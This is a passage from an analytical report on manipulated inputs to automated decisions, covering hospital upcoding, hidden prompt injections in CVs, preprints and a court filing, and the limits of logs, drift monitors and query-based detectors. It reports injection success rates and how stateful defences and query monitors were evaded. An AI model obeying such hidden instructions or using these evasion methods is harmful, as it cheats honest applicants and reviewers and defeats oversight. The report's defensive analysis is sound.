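| Diagnosis rose by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The insurers conclude that the coding changed without any change in the patients. Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members work in hospital finance, disputes this in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). Doctors treat many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion does not disprove the diagnosis.

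The figures partly support both sides. The fast-growing hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, so correcting earlier under-recording could account for nearly half of their rise. But they went on to record the diagnosis one and a half times as often as the others, which catching up does not explain. Selecting hospitals by growth also tends to pick out those with unusually low starting rates.

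An audit by one Blue Cross insurer provides more direct evidence. The insurer examined a hospital system where the share of maternity patients with the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years, and fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. The insurer's own obstetrician helped judge the charts, and the system was one of the most extreme in the country, so the result can't be applied to hospitals in general.

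In September 2026 the insurers' association published a broader analysis. Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that the share of stays billed as medically complex rose from 37% to 40% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, costing Blue Cross insurers an estimated $942 million. About $653 million of that came from roughly 55,000 additional complex cases, or about $11,800 each, according to Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI*. At the hospitals with the fastest growth, more bowel operations were billed as complex, while intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and length of stay were similar or lower. The new analysis partly answers Stack because it no longer relies on one treatment.

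In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association (AHA) gives a different explanation, that hospital patients are older and sicker and simpler cases have moved to outpatient clinics. Its evidence includes a rise of about 5% in the case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But that index is an average of the weights of the payment groups, so added codes raise it whether or not patients are sicker. The companies that make the tools say they are correcting years of under-documentation, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*.

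Trilliant Health, a company that advises insurers and hospitals, studied six health systems that had announced they were using AI to write notes, and found that visits there shifted towards better-paid billing codes. According to HFMA, Trilliant thought fraud was unlikely because it would have required a conspiracy among doctors in unrelated organisations or among the makers of the tools. Unrelated hospitals could also drift the same way without conspiring, because they face the same prices and buy similar software. An unsupported diagnosis might then reach the insurer without anyone at the hospital meaning to deceive, which would make it an error rather than an adversarial input.

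Neither side has shown how much of the rise AI caused. Wennberg and colleagues write that the rise coincided with the spread of AI tools, but they also cite research that found the same shift towards costlier codes in 2012–16 and 2014–19, before hospitals had generative AI. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* states that $663 million of inpatient spending "may be tied" to AI and that $1.67 billion of outpatient spending may be linked to aggressive coding. HFMA made a stronger claim when it added the two figures together and reported that AI-enabled coding "drove" $2.3 billion.

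Hospitals also accuse insurers of using automation against them. The AHA says insurers' programs cut payments for complex cases without anyone reading the medical record, and that insurers often reverse these cuts on appeal. It also says insurers exaggerate illness when they can profit from it. The government pays private Medicare plans more for sicker members, and upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to those plans, according to a 2025 report by Congress's Medicare advisers. Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, calls the contest the "AI coding wars" and thinks the truth about the higher codes is probably somewhere between the two accounts.

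### Recordings of patients who never agreed

In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against 324 people in its annual round of health-fraud cases. Five defendants in Illinois allegedly used AI to fabricate recordings of patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, agreeing to receive medical products. Prosecutors say the defendants obtained the patients' details through theft and deceptive marketing and sold them to laboratories and equipment suppliers, which billed for $703 million. Medicare and supplementary insurers paid about $418 million.

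These sums cover the whole alleged scheme, and the announcement does not attribute any part of them to the recordings. The claims needed only patient numbers and plausible codes, and a supplier would need a recording mainly if an auditor asked for proof of consent. The announcement does not show that a classifier judged the recordings, so the case is better evidence of forged paperwork than of evading a classifier.

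### Photographs of damage

Car and home insurers often accept photographs instead of sending an assessor, which gives the claimant full control of the picture. The alterations that Amerirad and colleagues list for medical scans would also work on a photo of a car bumper: pasting in part of another image, duplicating part of the same one, or retouching it.

Allianz UK reported in 2024 that cases involving edited pictures, videos or documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. In one case, someone copied a photograph of a van from social media, added a crack to the bumper and submitted it with a false repair invoice for more than £1,000. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of cases, since a rise from one to four is also 300%. Insurers also find more cases when they check more closely. Firms that sell detection software publish surveys about altered claims too, and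 they benefit when the problem looks large.

An insurer can catch the van trick by searching the internet for the original photograph. That search fails if AI has generated the whole picture, because there is no original. The insurer would then have to check something outside the image, such as the repair garage's records or the car itself.

### Who pays

The insurer pays first and recovers much of the cost through premiums. Wennberg and colleagues estimate that Blue Cross inpatient costs per member rose by about 9% between 2023 and 2024, and that more intensive coding accounted for about a fifth of the rise, or 1.8 percentage points. If inpatient costs average $2,000 per member a year, that is $36 per member. A 2026 industry report described by Fortune (2026) ranked AI as the top new pressure on costs, but not the biggest driver overall.

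Some patients pay part of a price increase themselves, while others notice no difference. A patient who owes 20% of a hospital bill would pay another $2,360 if the price rose by $11,800, unless they had already reached their yearly out-of-pocket limit.

A false diagnosis can also stay in a patient's record. At the audited hospital system, 23.5% of maternity patients had the anaemia diagnosis, and more than 80% of the audited cases were unsupported. If those cases were typical, about 19 in 100 new mothers there left with a diagnosis they should not have had. A later doctor might plan the next birth around a haemorrhage that never happened, and a life insurer that asks about past illness might charge more. Language models that summarise records could repeat the error, since they tend to treat hospital notes as accurate.

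None of the billing studies measured this harm. A patient whose insurer pays the whole bill may never see the code and so have no reason to ask the hospital to correct it.

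## Hidden text in job applications and other screened documents

A job applicant can put text in a CV that the employer's software reads but the recruiter never sees, unlike billing codes, which anyone at the insurer can read. Researchers have hidden text in web pages and medical images in the same way. The best evidence that ordinary people hide text this way comes from hiring, because recruitment firms keep the files.

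### How one file holds two texts

A PDF, the usual format for a CV, stores characters with their position, font, size and colour. A viewer uses all of this to draw the page, but software that extracts the text generally keeps the characters and ignores how they look. A recruiter therefore can't see a sentence in white type on a white page, but the software extracts it like any other text. Applicants can also hide text by making it too small to notice or placing it beyond the page's edge or behind something else. Some may put text in metadata, the fields that describe a file or profile and need not appear on the page.

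*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems typically sort a CV's extracted text into fields such as skills and education, and often match keywords before doing anything more elaborate. In a hypothetical example, an employer asks for ten skills, and an applicant's CV lists four in visible text and five more hidden in white type. The extraction software finds all nine, so the match score is 9/10 instead of 4/10. With a threshold of 6/10, the system passes the CV to the next stage, where a language model may rate it using the same extracted text. A recruiter who opens the file sees four skills and a high score.

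### How many CVs contain hidden text

Recruiters can find hidden text by chance. The Star (2025) reports that a recruiter surnamed Taylor noticed a line addressed to a chatbot only after changing a CV's font to all black. According to People Matters, an employer filling a legal and compliance job found about 1,500 characters of white text in one application.

The staffing company ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, about 10% of those it scans with AI, according to Entrepreneur. Its head of AI told The Independent that the share among all its CVs was probably a "single digit percentage". The hiring platform Greenhouse put its own share at 1% for the first half of 2025. These reports do not define hidden text, so the companies may be counting different things.

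Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 real CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. Their detector searches for tiny or camouflaged text, then uses a language model to judge whether the passage looks like deliberate manipulation.

| | Recent applications, July 2024 to November 2025 | Employers' tracking systems, July 2019 to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CVs examined | 83,277 | 113,405 |
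| CVs flagged | 993 (1.19%) | 1,037 (0.91%) |
| Share of flagged CVs with instructions to the software | 9.5% | 4.3% |

The researchers call all of these prompt injections, but more than 90% contained no instructions, only material such as lists of skills or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Those are evasion but not prompt injection as this report uses the term. About 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or seven in 10,000, contained commands. None used the meaningless-looking strings that optimisation algorithms produce, which fits what Apruzzese and colleagues found among phishers.

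Hidden keywords are also older than language-model screening. The share of flagged CVs in the tracking systems was between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, but the rate was back in its earlier range by the end of the data. The number of such CVs may still be growing because the number of applications is growing.

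The researchers consider 1% a conservative lower bound, but this is less certain because they estimate that about 14% of the detector's flags are mistakes. They also checked 100 CVs that two detectors had passed as clean and found no hidden text. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% among the 61,151 CVs in that group, which would be about 1,800 CVs, more than twice as many as the detector had flagged in the same data.

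### How far added text moves a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job. Over 100 rounds with the CVs in random order, they compared one CV's rank with and without an added sentence. One version of the sentence praised the candidate, and the other told the model to rank the candidate first. The sentence was in plain text, so the experiment measured its effect on a model that had already received it.

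In one pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In the other, five candidates had ten years of experience and the other five had five years. The table shows the average number of places gained and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which the rank improved.

| Pool and added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Equal candidates, praise | 4.2 (86%) | 0.6 (7%) |
| Equal candidates, command | 4.1 (85%) | 2.4 (60%) |
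| Less experienced candidate in the mixed pool, praise | 3.0 (41%) | 0.0 (7%) |
| Less experienced candidate in the mixed pool, command | 6.5 (93%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so the largest possible average gain is 4.5 places, and the gain with DeepSeek was close to that. In the mixed pool, the less experienced candidates would normally rank sixth to tenth, or eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places puts them between first and second. The abstract says weaker candidates can "occasionally" outrank better ones, but with DeepSeek and a direct command they normally did.

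Many attempts failed on GPT-4o-mini. Praise almost never helped, and the command did not improve the weaker candidate's rank in 54% of rounds.

The gains also shrink as more applicants use the trick, because a ranking has only one first place. Suppose *k* of ten equal candidates add a sentence that always works. They fill the top *k* places, so on average

each of them gains (10 − *k*)/2 places, and each of the others loses *k*/2.

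If one of ten candidates cheats, that candidate gains 4.5 places on average and the other nine lose half a place each. If eight cheat, each gains only one place, while the two honest candidates lose four each. DeepSeek's results roughly followed this pattern, with the benefit close to zero once about 80% of the CVs contained the sentence.

### Ratings instead of ranks

*AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that rated 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements as no match, potential match or strong match. The researchers hid four kinds of text in the profiles: a command, keywords, invented experience, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They placed each kind at four positions, including fields such as the candidate's name, and counted an attack as successful if the rating rose. They then repeated the test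 after telling the models to reject anyone trying to cheat. The table averages the results over all types and positions.

| Model | Ratings raised | Ratings raised despite the warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 95% | 32% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 21% | 13% |

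Most attempts failed on most models. Attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded 95% of the time when it answered quickly and 21% of the time when it reasoned at length. The true effects may be somewhat smaller, because some ratings would have risen by chance if a model had judged an unaltered profile twice, and the measure does not subtract these.

*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (Wirth, 2026), a small case study, suggests that reasoning may be less protective against hidden text. It gave an ordinary and a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 the CVs of three invented applicants for a data science job. White text in the weakest CV, from a supermarket cashier with a business degree, told the model to choose him over a woman with a PhD in computational linguistics, and both versions did. The ordinary version invented technical skills for him, which a recruiter could check against the CV. The reasoning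 version argued that he would fit in better as a native German speaker, which is harder to refute. The study did not measure how often this happens.

Success also depended on the kind of text. In Mu and colleagues' test, the false notice about relaxed requirements raised 68% of ratings by a reasoning version of the small model Qwen3 8B, while hidden keywords raised 14%. Real applicants overwhelmingly choose keywords, which may work better in real screening systems. The experiment gave the profile directly to a language model, but Zhang and colleagues expect a real system's parser to discard a bare command and file a hidden skill under "skills".

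Nobody appears to have measured how well hidden text works in live hiring. Zhang and colleagues chose not to test this, and their data did not include hiring decisions. Recruiters told Built In (*Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms*) that hidden prompts do not influence their software. ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer thought white text worked but accounted for perhaps 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected CVs, according to Fortune (2024). The experiments did not cover the newest models, which may respond differently.

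### Research papers with instructions to AI reviewers

Scientific conferences ask researchers to review each submitted paper, and some reviewers hand the job to a chatbot. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints (papers that authors post publicly before formal review). The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science.

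Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers by searching the preprint server arXiv for phrases such as "give a positive review". Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept and two for both. The other three dictated an outline for the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. The same search of four other preprint servers found none. Lin thinks the real number is higher, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

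It is unclear how well the instructions worked. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user had asked the chatbot for a critical review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) found hidden text in a handful of its accepted 2025 papers. Its *Publication Ethics* page calls such text scientific misconduct. The organisers did not reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked their travel, but they contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board. One co-author, at the South Korean university KAIST, told Nikkei Asia that the text was inappropriate and that the paper would be withdrawn.

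### Was the text a trap?

A professor at Waseda University in Tokyo who co-wrote one of the papers defended the hidden text as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the text punishes only those who break the rule.

Some reviewers did break the rules, as ICML showed a year later. But a hidden request for praise is a poor trap, because the organisers can't tell whether a chatbot or an impressed human wrote a positive review, and the author gets a better score either way. Lin suggests that an honest trap would ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. All 18 papers asked for praise. Their near-identical wording suggests that authors copied it from each other, so Lin does not assume that each of them set out to deceive.

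ICML also rejects the argument that the ban on AI reviews excuses the authors. It points out that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct, even though reviewers may not accept bribes.

For its 2026 conference, ICML set a trap of its own, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any AI to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, which allows

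170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14 billion

pairs, so a reviewer would hardly ever use the right pair by accident. The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and a person checked every case, in part to make sure the reviewer was not simply reporting the hidden text.

ICML flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It requires some authors to review in order to have their own papers considered, and it rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of these reviewers. The hidden instruction probably caught only careless reviewers, since anyone who knew about it could avoid it. AI models also did not always follow it, though in tests before the deadline most did so more than 80% of the time.

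### White text in a Connecticut court

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion on 24 July 2026 with tiny white text at the top and bottom. The text instructed any AI model reviewing the document to produce output that agreed with the filing and to treat an earlier ruling against him as an error. 404 Media found the text after downloading the filings from the court's website (Koebler, 2026, *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing Telling AI to Side With Them*).

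The judge, Walter Spader, noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the filings on paper, according to Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). He warned Elliott and called a hearing, but Elliott kept hiding messages, including a link to a SpongeBob SquarePants video.

Elliott told the court that he had been auditing its AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. He argued to 404 Media that the text would do nothing if the court used no AI, and would prove the court's use of AI if it did. This argument has the same flaw as the professor's defence, because if the motion had succeeded, Elliott could not have told whether he had persuaded a program or the judge. Spader did not believe him. The judge pointed out that Elliott could have addressed the court's possible use of AI in visible words that everyone could answer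 (Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*).

The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text had no effect on any ruling. Spader punished the attempt anyway because it targeted AI tools that any reader, including the other side's lawyers, might use. Elliott may continue his lawsuit but must now file everything on paper and in person.

Two lawyers hid an instruction in a filing to a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, and the court's AI system flagged the passage before the model processed it, according to Mondaq's *The Court Prompt Injection Was The Harmless One*. In May 2026 the court fined them 10% of the amount in dispute, or about $16,000, and referred them to the bar.

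### Honest applicants and false accusations

Applicants who use hidden text successfully take interview places from others. If an employer interviews the top three of ten equally qualified candidates, each has a 30% chance of an interview. If one candidate succeeds with hidden text, the other nine compete for two places and each has a 22% chance. If three succeed, no places are left for the other seven. The rejected applicants are unlikely to find out why they lost.

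Measures against cheating can also hurt honest applicants. The Star reports that some recruiters automatically reject anyone who tries to trick their software. Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 793 of 62,029 CVs in one comparison, and they estimate that about 110 of those were flagged wrongly. The usual causes were decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers. Their second detector, which compares a picture of the page with the extracted text, made fewer mistakes but would have cost about $2,680 for all the CVs instead of $20. The researchers checked 100 of the CVs that both detectors flagged, and all 100 had been manipulated.

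Detectors built to find prompt injection in general did much worse. In a test with 10,000 CVs, 100 of them manipulated, one detector caught only five of the manipulated CVs and another caught only seven. A third caught 87 but also wrongly flagged about 9,600 of the 9,900 unmanipulated CVs.

Warning the model about cheats has a similar drawback. Mu and colleagues report that their warning cut successful attacks by 10.1% and raised false rejections by 12.5%. If these are percentage points and 100 of 10,000 applicants cheat, the warning would stop about ten attacks and turn away about 1,240 more honest applicants.

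Finding hidden text also does not show who put it there. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) adopted traps like ICML's for 2026. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about the traps online. The organisers say they have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who don't ask won't hear this.

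An employer could avoid most such accusations by giving the software only what a person can see. Text recognition run on an image of the page generally misses white type on a white background, and Lin recommends comparing its output with the directly extracted text to find hidden passages. If the software scored only the recognised text, hidden skills would not raise an applicant's score, and the recruiter would not have to decide whether the applicant had meant to cheat.

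## Why ordinary logs rarely reveal a manipulated decision, and which records can

An employer can find hidden text in a CV by comparing the page a person sees with the text the software extracted. This requires the original file, but an ordinary decision log holds only the extracted text, the score and the outcome. In the other six cases, the system's records also lacked what someone needed to find the manipulation.

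### The seven cases side by side

| Case | What changed | Who gained | What the log would show | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and loans | An amount, a time, or one answer on a form | Thieves or applicants, so far only in tests | Valid fields and a score below the threshold | Nothing; the researchers knew which records they had altered |
| Remote identity checks | The video, the selfie or the photo on the document | Invoice sellers in Shanghai, bank fraudsters in Amsterdam | A matching face and a passed liveness check | An invoice investigation; a woman's passport beside a man's selfie |
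| Phishing pages | Logos, company names, layout | Phishers | A low or uncertain similarity score | Researchers looking at screenshots; recipients' reports |
| Medical images | Faint noise, or whole tumours | Nobody known, only tests | A diagnosis, often with high confidence | The researchers had the unaltered images |
| Medical language models | A hidden instruction or a false note | Nobody known, only tests | A fluent answer with ordinary reasons | The researchers had planted the text |
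| Medical bills | Diagnosis codes | Hospitals | Consistent codes and a score too low for review | An audit of patients' charts; comparison between hospitals |
| Job applications and other documents | Text that only software reads | Applicants, authors, one litigant | Extracted text and a good rating | Scans of the files; a font turned black; white space on paper |

Only the phishing researchers worked from a real system's usage logs. The published accounts of the other cases do not reproduce the logs, so the fourth column is inferred from how each system works. Hospitals dispute the medical billing case, saying the added codes were correct.

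The phishing study is the only case where the log provided a useful lead, because the detector had marked the pages as uncertain, though few of the marked pages turned out to be manipulated. In the other real cases the first clue came from elsewhere. Two of these clues were mistakes by the fraudsters, the mismatched passport in Amsterdam and the lagging face swap in Murcia, so the table probably leaves out more careful fraudsters.

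### A valid input and an acceptable score

Suppose the thief with the Belgian card number waits until noon and buys the headphones from a shop the cardholder often uses. The log entry then lists €240, electronics, a familiar shop, a score of 0.015 and an acceptance. All of these details are accurate, but the log has no field to show that someone other than the cardholder made the payment.

Honest customers produce thousands of entries like this one. The loan application that passed after a change to one field would look just as ordinary. Searching the log for extreme values would not help either, because small changes seldom produce them. Input validation failed in the FraudBench tests for the same reason.

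Logs also tend to keep the result of a step but not the material that went into it. An identity check may store a face-match score of 0.71 but not whether a camera produced the video. A hospital's system stores a diagnosis but not whether the scan changed after it left the scanner, and an insurer's system stores the code for anaemia but not the blood test. This is partly to save space, since a log entry takes up perhaps 200 bytes and a short video five megabytes, or 25,000 times as much.

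Storing more fields like the amount, the video or the codes would add little, because the submitter supplied them and they show what the submitter wanted the system to receive. The records that help come from sources the submitter does not control, or did not think to control.

### Ground truth comes late or never

An ordinary log could still reveal a manipulation later if someone added the true outcome to the entry, but for accepted cases this happens slowly or not at all. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that a bank's investigators can check only a limited number of alerts. If a payment raised no alert, the bank learns that it was fraudulent only when the customer reports it, and some customers rarely look at their statements.

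*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports how long one real system took to block cards that thieves had used. It had blocked only 1% of them within an hour of the first fraud, and a large majority within a week to ten days. On about 66% of the accounts, at least four more payments followed the first fraud within the same day, though the cardholder may have made some of them. These later payments are a useful record because a run of odd purchases makes the first one look more suspicious. A bank that rescored old payments using newer ones could find some frauds before the customer did.

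Those delays cover only frauds that somebody eventually found. The bank records unreported frauds as genuine payments, which is the error that the Milan poisoning attack exploited. Card fraud is also relatively easy to notice, because the cardholder gets a statement. A loan may take years to default, and a default doesn't prove that the applicant lied. Someone whose face was used to open an account at an unfamiliar bank receives no statement, and a rejected job applicant seldom learns who got the interview.

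### A few cases do not move the averages

Because outcomes arrive late, companies watch in the meantime for drift, a change in the data or in how the data relate to the correct answers. They need to watch because machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton put it in *Failing Loudly* (2018).

A common drift measure in finance is the population stability index. The company sorts scores into bands and compares the share of cases in each band now (*a*) with the share in an earlier period (*e*):

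index = sum over all bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*).

Many companies treat an index value above 0.2 as a significant shift. Suppose a bank uses ten bands that each held 10% of payments last year, and thieves move 20 of this month's million payments from the highest band to the lowest. The lowest band now holds 10.002% of payments and the highest 9.998%, so the index is about 0.000000008, which is 25 million times smaller than the 0.2 threshold. Chance alone would change the number of payments in a band by about 300 from month to month.

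Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this sort of monitoring on about 590,000 online payments, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before it was known which were fraudulent. The monitoring detected changes to the payments themselves every time, but it detected nothing when the payments looked the same and only the link between their features and fraud had changed. No monitor can detect that kind of change without outcome data, and a thief who imitates ordinary customers causes it.

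Some companies also estimate their model's error rate from its own scores. This works if the model is calibrated, but manipulated payments make the estimate too low. Twenty fraudulent payments manipulated to score 0.015 add only 20 × 0.015 = 0.3 to the estimated number of frauds, instead of 20. Solozobov notes that such estimates typically become too optimistic when the underlying pattern changes, which is when a company most needs them.

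Averages do reveal manipulation when many people do it at once. Any monitoring would have picked up the jump in anaemia diagnoses at the hospital system that a Blue Cross insurer audited, but it would not have shown whether the new codes were false or were overdue corrections.

### Eighteen true alarms among ten thousand

A company could instead check each input and raise an alarm if it looks manipulated. Suppose 20 out of a million decisions involve manipulation, and the alarm catches 90% of these and wrongly goes off for 1% of the rest.

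| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ordinary | about 10,000 | about 989,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | about 10,018 | about 989,982 | 1,000,000 |

Only one alarm in 557 is true. If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the company needs about 1,670 hours, roughly a year of one employee's work, to find 18 cases. Staff who see so many false alarms may also stop checking carefully.

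In general, if *r* is the share of manipulated cases, *h* the share of them that the alarm catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*r* × *h* / (*r* × *h* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

When *r* is this small, the false-alarm rate *f* matters far more than the catch rate *h*. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would find two more cases, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would save about 9,000 checks. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 55,000.

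Combining alarms can also raise the share of alerts that are real. If two alarms with these error rates were independent, and the company acted only when both went off, it would catch about 16 of the 20 cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 20), with about 100 false alarms. About one in seven alerts would be real. But two models that examine the same picture tend to make the same mistakes, so the alarms would need to use different kinds of evidence to be independent.

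### Why a better detector is hard to build

Researchers have tried for years to build detectors that recognise an adversarial input from the input alone. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed methods and bypassed all of them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) later explained why such failures should be expected, by proving that a detector that withstands changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

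The argument is short. Call a detector robust for a genuine image *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every altered version within ε of *x*, either gives the right answer or rejects the image. Now take an altered version *x̂* that lies within ε/2 of *x*. If the detector accepts *x̂*, use its answer, which must be right. If it rejects *x̂*, search all the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and use the answer for that image, *x*′. The search always finds something, because *x* itself is in the area and the detector accepts it. And the distance from *x* to *x*′ is at most

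ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so *x*′ is within the range where the detector never accepts a wrong answer. The new classifier therefore gets *x̂* right without rejecting anything. The same reasoning tells engineers that a code able to detect a certain number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

The search this classifier relies on would take far too long to run in practice. But the classifier needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing power, probably limits today's robust classifiers. A detector with surprisingly good results therefore deserves the same suspicion as a classifier with surprisingly good results at half the distance. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One was reported to handle 75% of images at a distance where the matching robust classifier handled 30%. Most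 of these detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, not against an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it.

The theorem depends on a distance between inputs and applies best to faint noise in a scan. Tramèr points out that it does not cover visible patches, because the usual measure of their size is not a proper distance. It also does not apply directly to a prepared video or an invented discharge note, because neither is a small alteration of an existing input.

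*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) later proved a more general result. For every classification task that a computer can learn efficiently, there is either a defence that withstands every attacker with much less computing power, or an attack that fools every defender with much less computing power, or both. Those defenders flag the attack's inputs about as often as normal ones. "Much less" means roughly the square root, for example a million operations against a million million. The proof does not show which of the two exists for fraud detection or mammograms, so a bank can conclude only that a strong defence may be impossible.

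*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a related result for language models. For some models, any filter with much less computing power than the model will either miss some harmful prompts or block some harmless ones, because the model can process material that the filter cannot. The model in the proof may behave in contrived ways, but hospitals and employers that put a small filter in front of a large model have the same setup.

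### Repeated probing leaves a trail

Attackers who don't know the target model often have to test many variations before one gets through. The sequence of queries is unusual, even though each one may look harmless. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping each account's recent queries and comparing every new one with them. Their system converts each picture into a short list of numbers and calculates the average distance from the new query to its nearest neighbours in the account's history. If the distance is too small, the service can close the account. They set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

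*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) compares allowing unlimited queries to a classifier with letting a stranger guess passwords forever, which nobody would do. It reports that a record of only the past 50 queries was enough to catch the standard attacks easily.

An attacker can respond by using many accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) counters this by storing hashes of the pictures from all accounts together and rejecting any new picture whose hashes overlap too much with those of an earlier one. No attack succeeded in the paper's tests. The system empties the store once a day, but by the paper's estimate an attacker who kept waiting for this would need about three years.

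Three years later, Feng, Hooda and colleagues raised the success rate of attacks on Blacklight and three similar defences from almost 0% to almost 100% (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). An attacker can learn from early rejections how different the queries must be to avoid detection, then keep them that far apart for the rest of the attack. Defences that compare queries one pair at a time also reject honest users who submit similar pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) proposes linking queries in a graph so that the defence can assess the whole pattern.

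The latest version also uses the model's scores. An attacker chooses each query based on how the model scored earlier ones, whereas a surveillance camera sends thousands of similar frames regardless of their scores. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, first look for similar queries and then test whether the scores are related over time. Their method caught up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false alarms, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier method, and it withstood the attack by Feng and colleagues. But a 6% false alarm rate would still mean up to 600 wrongly flagged customers out of 10,000, and someone will probably design an attack for this defence too.

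Almost all of this work concerns image classifiers that anyone can query. A thief who tests stolen cards sends each payment from a different person's account, and a hospital has honest reasons to submit hundreds of similar claims a day. An attacker who prepares everything on a surrogate model leaves no trail of test queries, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Lunghi and colleagues describe an attack designed to need few queries, so that counting them would not reveal it.

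Building that surrogate by copying the target can take many queries, which an attacker may spread over many accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated this for language models using a log of a million real chat messages. Fifty accounts cooperated, each sending about as many messages as an ordinary user. Monitors that checked one account at a time detected almost nothing. A monitor that tested for groups of accounts whose topics moved together detected simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

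That success depended on the cooperating accounts making up 14% to 50% of the accounts in view. At 2.5% or below, Khilar found no usable detector. Honest users also act together, for example when a class gets the same homework. If an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share π of weeks, and the operator accepts false alarms in a share α of weeks, a monitor that uses only the messages can catch the attackers in at most α/π of weeks. If π is 10% and α is 1%, that is at most one week in ten.

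The result changed when Khilar assumed that the operator had already identified 30% of the cooperating accounts from outside information, such as shared payment details. The monitor could then find 96% to 100% of the whole group. These figures assume ideal thresholds and a known group size, so a real operator would do worse.

### Device data, stored originals and links between cases

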